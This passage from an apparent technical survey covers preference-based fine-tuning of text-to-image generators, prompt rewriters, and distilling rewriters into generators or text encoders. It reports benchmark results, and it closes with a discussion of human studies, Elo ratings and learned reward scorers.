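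The team tested two versions on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Z-Image-Turbo, a fast distilled model, each with ten scoring models. In all 20 cases, one of the two versions gave the best result on new prompts. Improvements were up to 2.57 times as large as ReFL's, and the faster version used up to 74% fewer GPU-hours than DiffusionNFT for the same number of updates. In human comparisons, a model trained for one reward won up to 90% of the time. However, the reward must again be differentiable, so counting rules and text-reading programs can't supply the targets.

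Another way to save computing is to avoid training prompts whose images all score alike, since the generator learns little from them but they take as much computing to generate images for as any others. In tests reported in *SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026), generating and scoring images took about 56% of the time. Their system measures how strongly each prompt's images change the weights and trains a small text model to predict this for prompts it has not yet used. Prompts with high predictions are more likely to enter the next batch, but every prompt has some chance.

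With eight prompts per update, SPROUT needed about 44% as many updates as random selection to reach random selection's final GenEval score. The advantage also held on four reward models not used in training. The tests used only Stable Diffusion 1.5, which fails at many simple requests. Current generators succeed at more of them, so useful prompts should be rarer and choosing them may matter more, but nobody has yet measured this for SPROUT.

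### Preference training in released models

Several reports on image models released in 2026 describe a stage of reward-based training. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes the benefits qualitatively, chiefly finer texture and greater realism, and the later report by Xu and colleagues measures them.

Xu and colleagues used three reward models, each a vision-language model trained to score images from 1 to 5. One scores alignment with the prompt, one attractiveness, and one portraits, covering faces, skin, hair and common faults such as the wrong number of fingers. They also tried a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of images, but the generator produced cleaner images when the reward model was trained on scores for individual images. They say this is because a choice shows only which image is better, not how good either one is.

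Before training, the team kept only those prompts for which the original generator's images differed widely in score. The settings also mattered a great deal:

- Using classifier-free guidance both to draw the images and to update the weights made training unstable until the images fell apart. Leaving it out of both made the generator forget styles and famous faces. Using it only to draw the images worked.
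- Training on all 40 denoising steps led to reward hacking within a few rounds. The team therefore trained on a selection, mainly the noisy early steps that determine layout. ReFL, by contrast, trains on the late ones.

The finished model combines two specialists, one for generating images and one for editing them. The combined model learned by distillation to match the velocities of the specialist suited to each request. These are its scores on Qwen-Image-Bench before and after:

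| | Quality | Aesthetics | Alignment with prompt | Realism | Creativity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.3 | 57.1 | 57.6 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 55.2 |
| After reward training | 54.4 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 51.8 | 64.9 | 57.8 |

Fine-tuning raised the model's Elo rating from 1,115 to 1,193 in blind votes by people comparing pairs of images. On the usual Elo scale, that 78-point lead means the fine-tuned model would beat the base model about 61% of the time.

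*Lens* (2026), from Microsoft, fine-tuned a 3.8-billion-parameter generator with DiffusionNFT. For each training prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote ten things to check in the image, and the team added a general check that the image was coherent and physically plausible. GPT-4.1-mini then scored the images against this list. Training took 180 updates on 64 GPUs, and each update used 48 prompts with 24 images per prompt.

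The Lens team found that reward training on all 8,406 prompts produced a GenEval score of 0.930, compared with 0.916 for a quarter of them. Leaving out the prompts about lettering lowered accuracy on CVTG, a text-rendering test, from 0.869 to 0.832. Reward training therefore seems to improve mainly the kinds of picture its prompts cover, so a developer who wants broad improvement needs a varied set of prompts.

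The gains were smaller for the 5-billion-parameter model in *SeFi-Image* (2026), also trained with DiffusionNFT. Its score for rendering long texts rose from 0.967 to 0.978, removing about a third of the remaining errors, and its word accuracy on CVTG rose from 0.878 to 0.895, removing about a seventh. *Lance* (2026) describes a GRPO stage to improve text rendering, with a text-reading program as the reward and 20,000 prompts.

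These improvements are smaller than Flow-GRPO's increase from 0.63 to 0.95, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had much more room to improve, and Liu and colleagues trained it for one skill at a time. Qwen-Image-2.0 and Lens also use a language model to rewrite the user's request, so their developers don't treat reward training as a replacement for better prompts.

### Does training create new abilities?

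The most ambitious claim for fine-tuning is that it can make a generator reliable in ways that no prompt can. But the original generator may already have produced the right image on some seeds, and training may only have made those results common. In that case, a user could get the same benefit by generating several images and keeping the best.

Zhang and Liu (2026) tested this in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* using the released Flow-GRPO model. They took 553 GenEval prompts that were not in its training data and generated 32 images for each, before and after training, from the same seeds. An image counted as correct only if it had exactly the requested number of objects, which is stricter than GenEval's usual rule.

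| Skill | Before: single image correct | Before: at least one of 32 correct | After: single image correct | Original images needed to match one trained image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 5 |
| Colours on two objects | 37% | 90% | 79% | 8 |
| Position | 16% | 69% | 94% | More than 128 |

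For most skills, the original generator could already produce nearly every picture, and training saved the user between four and ten attempts. Using the same object detector to choose the best of eight images from the original generator recovered 90% of the gain on all skills except position.

Position was different. The original model failed all 32 attempts at each of 31 position prompts, including "a cup left of an umbrella". The trained model succeeded on those prompts 93% of the time, about as often as on the position prompts the original sometimes got right. Zhang and Liu call this unlocking. Even when the original drew both objects for one of these prompts, it arranged them correctly only 5% of the time, compared with 98% after training.

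This is compatible with the idealised formula behind Diffusion-DPO, in which an image with zero probability stays at zero. A prompt that fails in 32 attempts may still have a small chance of success, and a real generator uses the same weights for all prompts, whereas the formula treats each one separately. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 24 images has no success to learn from in 79% of cases. At 16%, the average for position prompts, that happens less than 2% of the time. Zhang and Liu propose that successes on the easier prompts train the generator to attend to words such as "left of", and that this carries over to prompts on which it had always failed.

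To see how the ability develops, they trained the original model again on position prompts alone. After 26,000 images, it had improved about as much as it would have with one extra attempt. After 78,000, it succeeded 45% of the time on previously unsolved prompts whose objects had both appeared in training, but only 14% of the time if neither had. The generator had apparently not learned a general rule for "left of" that worked equally well for any object. This was a single, much smaller training run, and the released model did far better on the same prompts.

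Training also made images generated from the same prompt more alike. A measure of their variety fell from 0.36 to 0.24, and the position prompts tended to produce one standard layout.

Zhang and Liu's experiment shows that training can achieve something that more attempts with the same prompt can't. It doesn't test different wording, though, and position is also the skill that Jiao and colleagues' prompt rewriter improved most on FLUX.1-dev, without changing the model's weights. Zhang and Liu used a different generator, but they attribute the problem to the original model's preference for certain layouts, which a detailed description of the layout might well overcome.

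Lettering may be a better candidate for an ability that requires training. Zhang and Liu also tested the Flow-GRPO model trained on text, using 200 prompts that quoted the exact words to draw. The original model got 42 of them wrong in all 32 attempts. The trained model got 37 of those 42 right at least once, and its average success rate across the 42 was 35%. Since the prompts already spelled out every letter, a rewriter would have had much less to add.

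## Methods between the prompt and the generator's weights

Besides improving the prompt or fine-tuning the generator, a developer can adjust the text vectors or the starting noise, which also shape the picture. Either adjustment leaves the user's words and the generator unchanged. Some researchers also claim that an improvement made in one part of the system can be transferred to another. For example, if a rewriter's longer version of "a cherry tree in winter" produces bare branches, a developer can train the generator to draw them from the short prompt and then stop using the rewriter.

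### Text vectors that match no words

A prompt has to consist of words, but the vectors that represent it can take any values, most of which correspond to no sentence. Textual Inversion, from Rinon Gal and colleagues, learns such a vector for a concept from example images. The user can then refer to the concept in ordinary prompts without describing it. PEZ, from Yuxin Wen and colleagues, also starts from a target image but searches for real tokens that approximate it. People can read the result, though it is less flexible than an unconstrained vector.

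In *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts* (2024), Deckers, Peters and Potthast adjust the vectors that encode the user's prompt and keep Stable Diffusion's weights frozen. Their program generates an image from the vectors, scores it and uses the gradient to move the vectors slightly towards a better score. In one test, it optimised a prompt's vectors for attractiveness over 300 rounds with a single seed. The average score also rose on 65 other seeds, so the improvement was not limited to one sample of noise.

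The attractiveness score didn't depend on the prompt, and the images could stop matching the request if the optimisation ran too long. Deckers and colleagues therefore suggest that users watch the images change and decide when to stop. IPGO changes less because it optimises only the vectors it adds around the prompt.

A person's choices can also replace the score. In a second version of the tool, the user sees five variations of the current image, picks one and chooses how far to move towards it. Eight people spent 20 rounds with this tool and 20 with ordinary prompting. Six preferred the image they had made with the tool, and participants found the tool less tedious than prompting. It helped most when they had no clear picture in mind. The evidence is weak because only eight people took part, and people's preferences seemed to change when the researchers regenerated the images from another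 seed.

### Training the text encoder with a reward

Optimising vectors separately for every prompt is slow. *TextCraftor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the text encoder to produce better vectors for any prompt. It uses the reward backpropagation described in the previous section, but updates the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and keeps the generator frozen.

The rewards were an attractiveness score, PickScore, HPSv2, and the CLIP similarity between image and prompt. The similarity term was essential. Training on attractiveness alone raised that score from 5.49 to 9.35 out of 10, but the model tended to draw the same kind of image whatever the prompt. With the similarity term, the score reached only 5.82, but the model still responded to different prompts.

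The team also trained the generator with the same rewards. These are the results on PartiPrompts:

| | Attractiveness | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.26 | 18.83 | 0.2703 |
| Original model, automatically extended prompts | 5.71 | 17.31 | 0.2599 |
| Trained text encoder | 5.88 | 19.16 | 0.2805 |
| Trained generator | 6.01 | 19.28 | 0.2867 |
| Both trained | 6.42 | 19.48 | 0.2900 |

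Training the generator gave slightly better scores than training the encoder, and training both gave the best. The scores are biased toward the trained models because they were also the training rewards, but human annotators also preferred the trained encoder's images, choosing them over the original model's in 71.7% of comparisons and over those from extended prompts in 81.3%. A simple public text generator extended the prompts, so the second result is only weak evidence about rewriters trained on the images their prompts produce.

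Using a trained encoder adds no computation to generating an image. It also lets the user blend the new vectors with the original ones in any proportion. Li and colleagues show pictures changing gradually from the original look to the one the reward model scores higher.

### Choosing or improving the starting noise

The simplest way to use the noise is to generate several images from different seeds and keep the best, a method often called best of n. It needs no training, and in Zhang and Liu's tests it recovered most of Flow-GRPO's gain on every skill except position. But the user has to generate all n images, and the method helps less with generators whose images barely change with the seed.

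*ReNO* (2024) improves the noise instead of drawing new samples. A reward model such as ImageReward scores the image, and ReNO uses the gradient of that score to adjust the noise before generating the image again. It is designed for generators that need only one denoising step, which keeps the gradient calculation short. ReNO raised scores on GenEval and T2I-CompBench by more than 20% in some cases, and brought a fast version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 close to DALL-E 3. However, each image took 20 to 50 seconds, so most of the speed advantage of a one-step generator was lost.

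| Method | What it changes | Cost of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | A vector for one concept | Optimisation once per concept |
| PEZ | A set of real tokens | A search for each target image |
| Embedding manipulation | All the text vectors of one prompt | Repeated generation, up to 300 rounds in one test |
| TextCraftor | The text encoder's weights | Training once, then nothing extra |
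| Best of n | The seed | n images instead of one |
| ReNO | The noise itself | 10 to 50 rounds, or 20 to 50 seconds per image |

The vectors or the noise have to be optimised again for each new request. Training a model's weights avoids that, and a rewriter can supply the training signal instead of a reward model.

### Distilling the rewriter into the generator

*PE-OPSD* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to treat a raw prompt as if it were the rewritten one. It uses two copies of the same generator, a student that receives the raw prompt and a teacher that receives the rewrite. At the start, the teacher's only advantage over the student is the fuller text.

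1. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol in the main tests, rewrites every training prompt in advance. An automatic check rejects rewrites that change or omit something the user asked for.
2. The student starts from noise and denoises it in the usual way, guided by the raw prompt.
3. At each step, the teacher receives the student's current latent and predicts a velocity for it, guided by the rewrite.
4. Training adjusts a LoRA on the student to bring its velocities closer to the teacher's.
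5. The teacher's weights move 0.1% of the way towards the student's, and the process repeats with new prompts.

With p₀ for the raw prompt and p for the rewrite, as before, the loss is

loss = average over steps of d² · ( v_student(x, t, p₀) − v_teacher(x, t, p) )²

where x is the latent the student has reached and d is the length of the next step. Suppose that for one number in the latent the student predicts a velocity of −1.0 and the teacher −1.4, and the step length is 0.1. The two steps would land 0.04 apart, so this number contributes 0.04², or 0.0016. The loss therefore measures how far apart the student and the teacher would be after one step from the same place.

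PE-OPSD trains the student on latents that the student reaches itself, which is called on-policy distillation, because the student later has to work without the teacher. If training used latents from the teacher's own run, these would soon contain the outline of a bare tree, and the student would learn how to finish it. When the student later works alone from "a cherry tree in winter", it may drift towards blossom in the first few steps and reach latents that were not in its training data. Training on the student's own latents lets the teacher correct that drift.

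Lin and colleagues compared it with two alternatives. One is off-policy distillation, which uses latents from the teacher's run. The other generates finished images from the rewrites and then fine-tunes the generator on those images with the raw prompts. These are the GenEval scores:

| Generator | Raw prompt, no training | Fine-tuned on images | Off-policy distillation | PE-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
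| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.628 | 0.718 | 0.770 | 0.797 |
| Z-Image | 0.650 | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.737 | 0.766 | 0.851 | 0.863 |

Using the student's own latents adds between 0.012 and 0.027. Most of the gain comes from learning the effect of the rewrites, whichever of these methods is used, although fine-tuning on images works poorly for Z-Image-Turbo, which is already distilled to run in a few steps. The extra training slightly reduced its visual appeal.

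### Can the student beat its teacher?

The next table compares each generator with the raw prompt, with the rewritten prompt, and with the raw prompt after distillation. GenEval2 uses harder prompts, and its score here falls sharply if an image misses even one requirement.

| Generator | GenEval: raw | Rewritten | Distilled | GenEval2: raw | Rewritten | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.628 | 0.743 | 0.797 | 0.176 | 0.220 | 0.226 |
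| Z-Image | 0.650 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.306 | 0.404 | 0.406 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.737 | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.341 | 0.479 | 0.501 |
| FLUX.2 Klein, base | 0.775 | 0.862 | 0.873 | 0.359 | 0.442 | 0.444 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.867 | 0.348 | 0.381 | 0.434 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.620 | 0.839 | 0.857 | 0.163 | 0.380 | 0.399 |

The distilled generator beats the rewriter in every row, which is surprising for a method that only imitates the rewriter's effect. This is partly because the teacher improves during training. With a frozen teacher, the student did about as well at first but levelled off at a lower score. But the teacher must change slowly. When its weights moved 10% of the way towards the student's at each update, the images developed obvious artefacts and scored below the original model's.

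The training prompts probably explain more of it. They came from the training sets for GenEval and GenEval2, so the student was trained on the kinds of request in those tests, while the rewriter was not. The effect is clearer with a weaker rewriter. Rewrites from PromptEnhancer's 7-billion-parameter model raised Z-Image's score from 0.650 to 0.684, while distilling the same rewrites raised it to 0.782. If the rewriter's mistakes vary from prompt to prompt, training on thousands of examples may average many of them out.

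Distillation helped less on other tests. On T2I-CompBench++, the average for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 0.51 to 0.55. On DPG-Bench, whose prompts are already long and detailed, the score barely changed (83.9 before and 83.8 after). This is a good sign, since distillation should not interfere with prompts that are already detailed enough. But the paper doesn't report the rewriter's own scores on these tests.

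Abdulrahman and colleagues made that comparison by rebuilding PE-OPSD for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a different rewriter and a broader set of training prompts. The distilled generator kept 82% of the rewriter's gain, instead of exceeding it, on eight benchmarks whose prompts mainly need more detail, and 31% on five whose prompts require the model to infer something. They were testing a competitor to their own method, but they matched the data and the number of training steps and trained weights. The claim that distillation beats rewriting therefore seems to hold mainly for prompts like the ones in training.

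Lin and colleagues had three paid assessors compare Z-Image-Turbo's images for 800 prompts. By majority vote, the distilled version won 66% of comparisons against the original model with raw prompts for prompt fidelity, and 58% for visual appeal. Assessors compared each method only with the original model, so the study doesn't show whether they would prefer the distilled model's images to those made from rewritten prompts.

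Training took 3 to 14 hours, depending on the generator, and did not slow image generation afterwards. By contrast, adding PromptEnhancer's 7-billion-parameter rewriter to Z-Image-Turbo increases the time per image from 0.88 to 8.5 seconds, and the 32-billion-parameter version increases it to 34 seconds. With fast generators, the rewriter can therefore account for nearly all of the waiting time.

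### Distilling the rewriter into the text encoder

A rewriter changes only the text that the generator receives. Abdulrahman and colleagues argue that its effect should therefore be trained into the text encoder. Their method, SUBTEXT, trains a LoRA on the encoder and keeps the generator frozen. It uses the same on-policy velocity matching as PE-OPSD. The student encodes the raw prompt, the teacher encodes the rewrite, and both pass their vectors to the same generator.

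Velocity matching in the encoder kept 93% of the rewriter's gain on what the paper calls elaboration prompts, which only need more detail, but only 20% on reasoning prompts, whose content the model has to infer. For example, a picture of "a student burning the midnight oil" should show someone studying late by lamplight, with no fire. The rewriter can add the word "lamp", but the encoder produces one vector for each token of the raw prompt, so it has to encode the lamp in the vectors for words such as "midnight" and "oil".

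SUBTEXT puts the missing content in its own token positions, separate from the prompt's. A short prompt doesn't fill all the positions an encoder accepts, and the unused ones contain padding tokens with no meaning. Some generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, read the encoder's output at these positions anyway, and SUBTEXT uses the first 96 of them as slots for added content. Qwen-Image-2.1 normally ignores padding, so for that model the method appends 96 padding tokens and lets the generator read them. The slots can draw on the prompt's words but not the reverse, so the slots don't change how the prompt itself is encoded.

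A second loss teaches the encoder what to put there:

1. The program finds the content words that appear in the rewrite but not in the raw prompt. For the cherry tree, these include "bare", "branches" and "snow". Training prompts gained about 33 such tokens on average.
2. A frozen copy of the original encoder processes the full rewrite. Its vectors for the added words become the targets.
3. The program pairs each target with a different slot, choosing the pairing with the lowest total cost. The cost of a pair is 1 minus the cosine similarity of its two vectors, so two vectors that point the same way cost nothing.
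4. Training reduces the average cost of the chosen pairs. Slots without a partner play no part in this loss.

Suppose there are two targets and two slots, with these costs:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "bare" | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| "snow" | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Matching "bare" to the slot where it has the lowest value would leave "snow" with slot 2, for a total of 1.1. The other pairing totals 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the program uses that one and the loss is 0.35. Word order in the rewrite makes no difference. When the team instead matched the added words to the slots in order, reasoning scores fell by 1.1 points.

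The full objective is

loss = velocity loss + λ · matching loss

with λ set so that both parts have equally strong gradients at the start of training. Language-model encoders need one correction, because even their vectors for unrelated words point in similar directions. In Qwen-Image-2.1's encoder, the average similarity between such words was 0.91, so almost any slot would appear to match almost any word. Subtracting the average vector first removes most of this overlap.

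### What SUBTEXT keeps and what it loses

Abdulrahman and colleagues trained on 65,612 prompts. About 12,000 of these were new reasoning prompts, which they generated because few suitable ones existed. Qwen3-VL-32B rewrote each prompt once. For testing, an AI judge checked every image against a list of requirements, and the score is the percentage of requirements met. The judge agreed with GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model, on 90% of requirements for general prompts and 86% for reasoning prompts.

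These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| | Elaboration | Share of rewriter's gain | Reasoning | Share of rewriter's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw prompt | 69.3 | – | 37.7 | – |
| Rewritten prompt | 72.1 | 100% | 50.8 | 100% |
| Velocity matching in the encoder | 71.9 | 93% | 40.3 | 20% |
| PE-OPSD, rebuilt | 71.6 | 82% | 41.7 | 31% |
| SUBTEXT | 72.4 | 110% | 43.0 | 41% |

On elaboration prompts, SUBTEXT matches the rewriter (its 0.3-point lead is within the margin of error). On reasoning prompts, it keeps twice as much of the gain as velocity matching alone, but still loses more than half of it. A second training run gave nearly the same scores.

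The slots seem to work as intended. When Abdulrahman and colleagues took only the slots from the trained encoder and kept the original encoder's vectors for the prompt itself, reasoning scores rose by 3.4 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 6.5 on FLUX.2 Klein. With slots from a different prompt, the trained encoder did worse on reasoning than it did without its trained slots. The generator was therefore using specific content in the slots, and the gain did not come merely from having more positions.

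Results on newer generators were similar:

| Generator | Elaboration: raw | Rewritten | SUBTEXT | Reasoning: raw | Rewritten | SUBTEXT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Klein | 85.3 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 47.4 | 61.8 | 52.8 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 76.9 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 42.0 | 61.6 | 53.4 |

On Qwen-Image-2.1, SUBTEXT kept 58% of the reasoning gain. Velocity matching alone kept 51% and did better than SUBTEXT on elaboration, with 87.8. The added positions therefore make less difference on the newest of the three generators than on the oldest.

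It's unclear why distillation loses so much of the reasoning gain. A LoRA with four times as many weights brought no improvement, so the size of the trained part doesn't seem to be the limit. Training the generator as well took 50% more compute and raised the share of the gain kept only from 41% to 46%, a difference within the margin of error. Longer training might help. The encoder may also be at a disadvantage because it has to produce all its vectors in a single pass, while a rewriter can work out its answer over many words.

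SUBTEXT did not make the images less appealing, as measured by reward models. On reasoning prompts, the average ImageReward score was 0.517 for raw prompts, 0.594 for rewritten ones and 0.702 for SUBTEXT. SUBTEXT scored highest even though its images met fewer of the requirements than the rewriter's, so ImageReward probably gives little weight to content that a prompt only implies. The paper includes no human ratings of the images.

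Changing only the encoder has a clear advantage over PE-OPSD because other generators with the same encoder can use the result. The encoder trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also worked in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-schnell without further training. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, it kept 88% of the rewriter's gain on elaboration and 34% on reasoning. In FLUX.1-schnell, it kept 73% and 36%. The trained encoder can also work with a generator already trained by reinforcement learning, including one trained with Flow-GRPO.

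Distillation has drawbacks that these scores don't measure. The student learns the rewriter's mistakes as well as its improvements, and using a weaker 8-billion-parameter rewriter as the teacher lowered both scores by more than a point. The added details also no longer exist as text, so users can't read or delete them. Some products also use the rewriter to filter unsafe requests. Abdulrahman and colleagues warn that SUBTEXT doesn't reproduce this filtering, so a product that removes its rewriter needs another safeguard.

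### Using a rewriter and a trained encoder together

A developer who distils a rewriter doesn't have to stop using it. Abdulrahman and colleagues gave the same rewrites to the original encoder and to the one trained with SUBTEXT. Time is relative to the original model with a raw prompt, which takes 4.29 seconds per image:

| Rewriter | Time with original encoder | Elaboration: original | Elaboration: SUBTEXT | Reasoning: original | Reasoning: SUBTEXT |
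|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 69.3 | 72.4 | 37.7 | 43.0 |
| 2 billion parameters | 1.06 | 69.5 | 72.5 | 39.5 | 44.4 |
| 8 billion | 1.11 | 70.9 | 73.0 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| 32 billion | 1.64 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 50.8 | 53.0 |

The trained encoder improves the results with every rewriter, including the one used to train it. Without a rewriter, it takes 1.01 times as long as the original model. For a product, the most useful combination may be the trained encoder with an 8-billion-parameter rewriter, which scores 48.7 on reasoning. That is 84% of the large rewriter's gain for about a sixth of its extra time. On elaboration, adding any rewriter to the trained encoder improves the score by less than a point, so a system could use the rewriter only for requests that need reasoning.

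The large rewriter adds much less delay here than in Lin and colleagues' tests, where a model of the same size increased the time for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 2.7 seconds to 35.9. Much of the difference is probably because their rewriter, PromptEnhancer, was trained to reason before writing the new prompt, whereas Qwen3-VL-32B returned only the prompt. The time that distillation saves depends on both the rewriter's size and how much it writes.

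### Training the rewriter and the generator together

In distillation, the rewriter stays fixed and the rest of the model adapts to it. In PromptRL, Wang and colleagues train the rewriter and the generator together, partly because rewording gives the generator more varied images to learn from, and partly because reinforcement learning can make a generator depend on the exact wording of its training prompts.

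They showed this by having a language model rephrase GenEval's prompts without changing their meaning. The rephrasing raised Stable Diffusion 3's score from 0.58 to 0.63 but lowered the scores of two fine-tuned generators, from 0.92 to 0.81 for one trained with Flow-GRPO and from 0.88 to 0.77 for one trained with DiffusionNFT. Adding a rewriter to a fine-tuned generator is therefore risky unless someone has tested the two together.

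PromptRL trains FLUX.1-dev alongside Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small language model:

1. For each prompt, the generator draws two images from the raw prompt and six from different rewrites.
2. The reward scores all eight, and GRPO compares each score with the group's average.
3. The generator learns from all eight images.
4. The language model learns only from the six rewrites.

The two models share scores but not gradients, so either could be replaced with another model of its kind. PromptRL reached the same GenEval score with about half as many images as Flow-GRPO applied to the generator alone.

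Keeping some raw prompts in the group turned out to be crucial. This table shows how the generator did on GenEval without its rewriter:

| Raw prompts in each group of eight | GenEval | Position only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Including a single raw prompt was worse than including none. The language model soon learned to write prompts that suited the generator better, so the one image from the raw prompt nearly always scored below average. GRPO then kept pushing the generator away from its images for that prompt, without a better example to push it toward. With two raw prompts, one image can score higher than the other, which gives the generator a better example to learn from.

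After training, the rewriter adds little to most scores:

| | GenEval | Lettering accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained generator alone | 0.94 | 0.97 | 24.01 |
| With its rewriter | 0.97 | 0.98 | 24.05 |

The original FLUX.1-dev scored 0.66 on GenEval, so the generator accounts for 0.28 of the total gain of 0.31 and the rewriter for the other 0.03. But the generator was trained partly on images made from the rewritten prompts, so some of its 0.28 is due to the rewriter. Wang and colleagues didn't train the same rewriter with a frozen generator, which would show how much the rewriter could improve the score alone. The only result they cite for a rewriter with a frozen generator is RePrompt's. Jiao and colleagues' SCOPE scored higher than RePrompt on the same generator, so a rewriter alone can close more of the gap than RePrompt's result suggests.

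Each column comes from a model trained for that score alone. A single model trained for all three, with each training prompt assigned to one reward, reached 0.93, 0.96 and 23.94. All of these scores are computed automatically.

The rewriter contributed more when the task was to edit an existing picture. The original editing model, FLUX.1 Kontext, averaged 1.19 on a reward model for edits, and adding an untrained rewriter lowered that to 1.01. After joint training, the generator averaged 1.36 alone and 1.43 with its rewriter. The language model can see the picture before it writes, so it can turn a vague instruction into one that names what the picture contains.

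## How preference is measured, and how scores rise without it

Automatic scorers measured most of the gains described so far, from both better prompts and fine-tuning, but a method can raise its scores without producing images that people prefer. A gain is therefore stronger evidence of human preference if the scorer agrees closely with people and the method never trained on it. Researchers check scorers against human judgements, which also contain errors.

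### Asking people to compare images

In a pairwise study, people see two images for the same prompt and pick the better one without knowing which method made each. Many of these studies are small. With 100 comparisons, the 95% margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points, so a method that wins 58 times may be no better than the other. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin is about 3 points. Both figures assume independent comparisons. A thousand votes from five people on 20 prompts provide less information, because each person's taste and each prompt's peculiarities affect many of the votes.

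The way researchers count ties can change a win rate considerably. In the human study of TARA on Stable Diffusion 1.5, TARA had 58% wins, 24% losses and 18% ties. Its win rate is 58% if ties count as losses, 67% if each counts as half a win and 71% if ties are left out. Each choice is defensible, but win rates are hard to compare between papers that treat ties differently.

Raters also disagree about which image is better. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this disagreement when they built HPDv3, the preference dataset in *HPSv3*. Annotators first had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and 9 to 19 people then judged each pair in the dataset. Average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for the earlier HPDv2. Of the annotated pairs, the team trained only on those with confidence above 95% in the shared choice. This removes careless votes,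 but also close calls where people's tastes really differ.

People agree much more about prompt fidelity. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked three people whether each image matched its prompt, and all three agreed 85.1% of the time. They asked about image quality separately so that raters would not mark down a correct image for being badly drawn. Across 1,200 such judgements in *UniGenBench++* (2025), individual annotators matched the human consensus 94.8% of the time, compared with 86% for an AI judge from Google's Gemini family. The AI judge wrongly failed images more often than it wrongly passed them.

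### From votes to ratings

Public arenas collect pairwise choices on a much larger scale. A visitor enters a prompt, two unnamed models each draw an image, and the visitor votes for one. The arena then converts the votes into a rating for each model, usually on the Elo scale from chess. If model A's rating is D points above model B's, the predicted chance that A wins a vote is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

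A lead of 100 Elo points means a 64% chance of winning. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, with one point of a reward model's score equal to about 174 Elo points. The ratings also predict results for pairs that were never compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time.

That prediction assumes that every model has one level of quality for all requests. If A is best at posters and C at portraits, the result depends on what visitors ask for. An arena also rates a whole product, including any hidden prompt rewriter, so a high rating could be due to the generator, the rewriter or both. The Boogu team avoided this problem in its blind votes by entering the same generator with and without its rewriter.

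### Learned preference scores

A reward model trained on human choices uses so little compute that it can score millions of images. Ma and colleagues tested the common reward models on four sets of human choices not used for training. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the higher score to the image people preferred, so guessing would get 50.

| Scorer | Human data used in training | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
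|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| LAION aesthetics | Ratings of single images | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageReward | 137,000 pairs | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 584,000 pairs | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 pairs | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 1.5 million pairs | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

PickScore and HPSv2 predict people's choices much better when those choices were collected in the same way as their training data than they do on some other datasets. On HPDv3, which includes images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev, every scorer older than HPSv3 is wrong about at least a third of the pairs. Papers from 2026 that report gains in ImageReward or PickScore are therefore using scorers that agree only weakly with people about newer images. HPSv3 has the best results here, but its developers also collected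 the HPDv3 choices.

These models differ in their inputs as well as their training data. LAION aesthetics, a small network on top of CLIP's image vectors, doesn't receive the prompt, so a beautiful picture of the wrong subject can still score highly. HPSv3 uses a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It predicts a range for each score as well as an average, so that pairs with doubtful labels affect its training less.

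Scorers are better at ranking generators than at judging single pairs, because averaging cancels out many individual errors. Across 11 generators, the correlation between a scorer's ranking and the human one was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.77 for ImageReward. But these generators ranged from Stable Diffusion 2.0 to FLUX.1-dev, and such large differences are easy to rank, whereas a study of prompting or fine-tuning usually compares two versions of the same generator. HPSv2 gave identical scores to three of the better generators.

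CLIPScore, an older measure of prompt fidelity, is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt. It can detect that a picture has the wrong subject, but it is poor at judging relations. Su and colleagues gave CLIP a picture and two captions that differed, for example, in whether an object was on the left or the right. On a test of such positions, CLIP picked the correct caption 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. So a prompt rewriter could get every position right and gain almost nothing on CLIPScore.

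### Checklist tests of prompt fidelity

Most newer tests break the prompt into requirements and check each one.

| Test | How it scores an image |
|---|---|
| TIFA | A language model writes questions about the prompt, a vision-language model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of expected answers |
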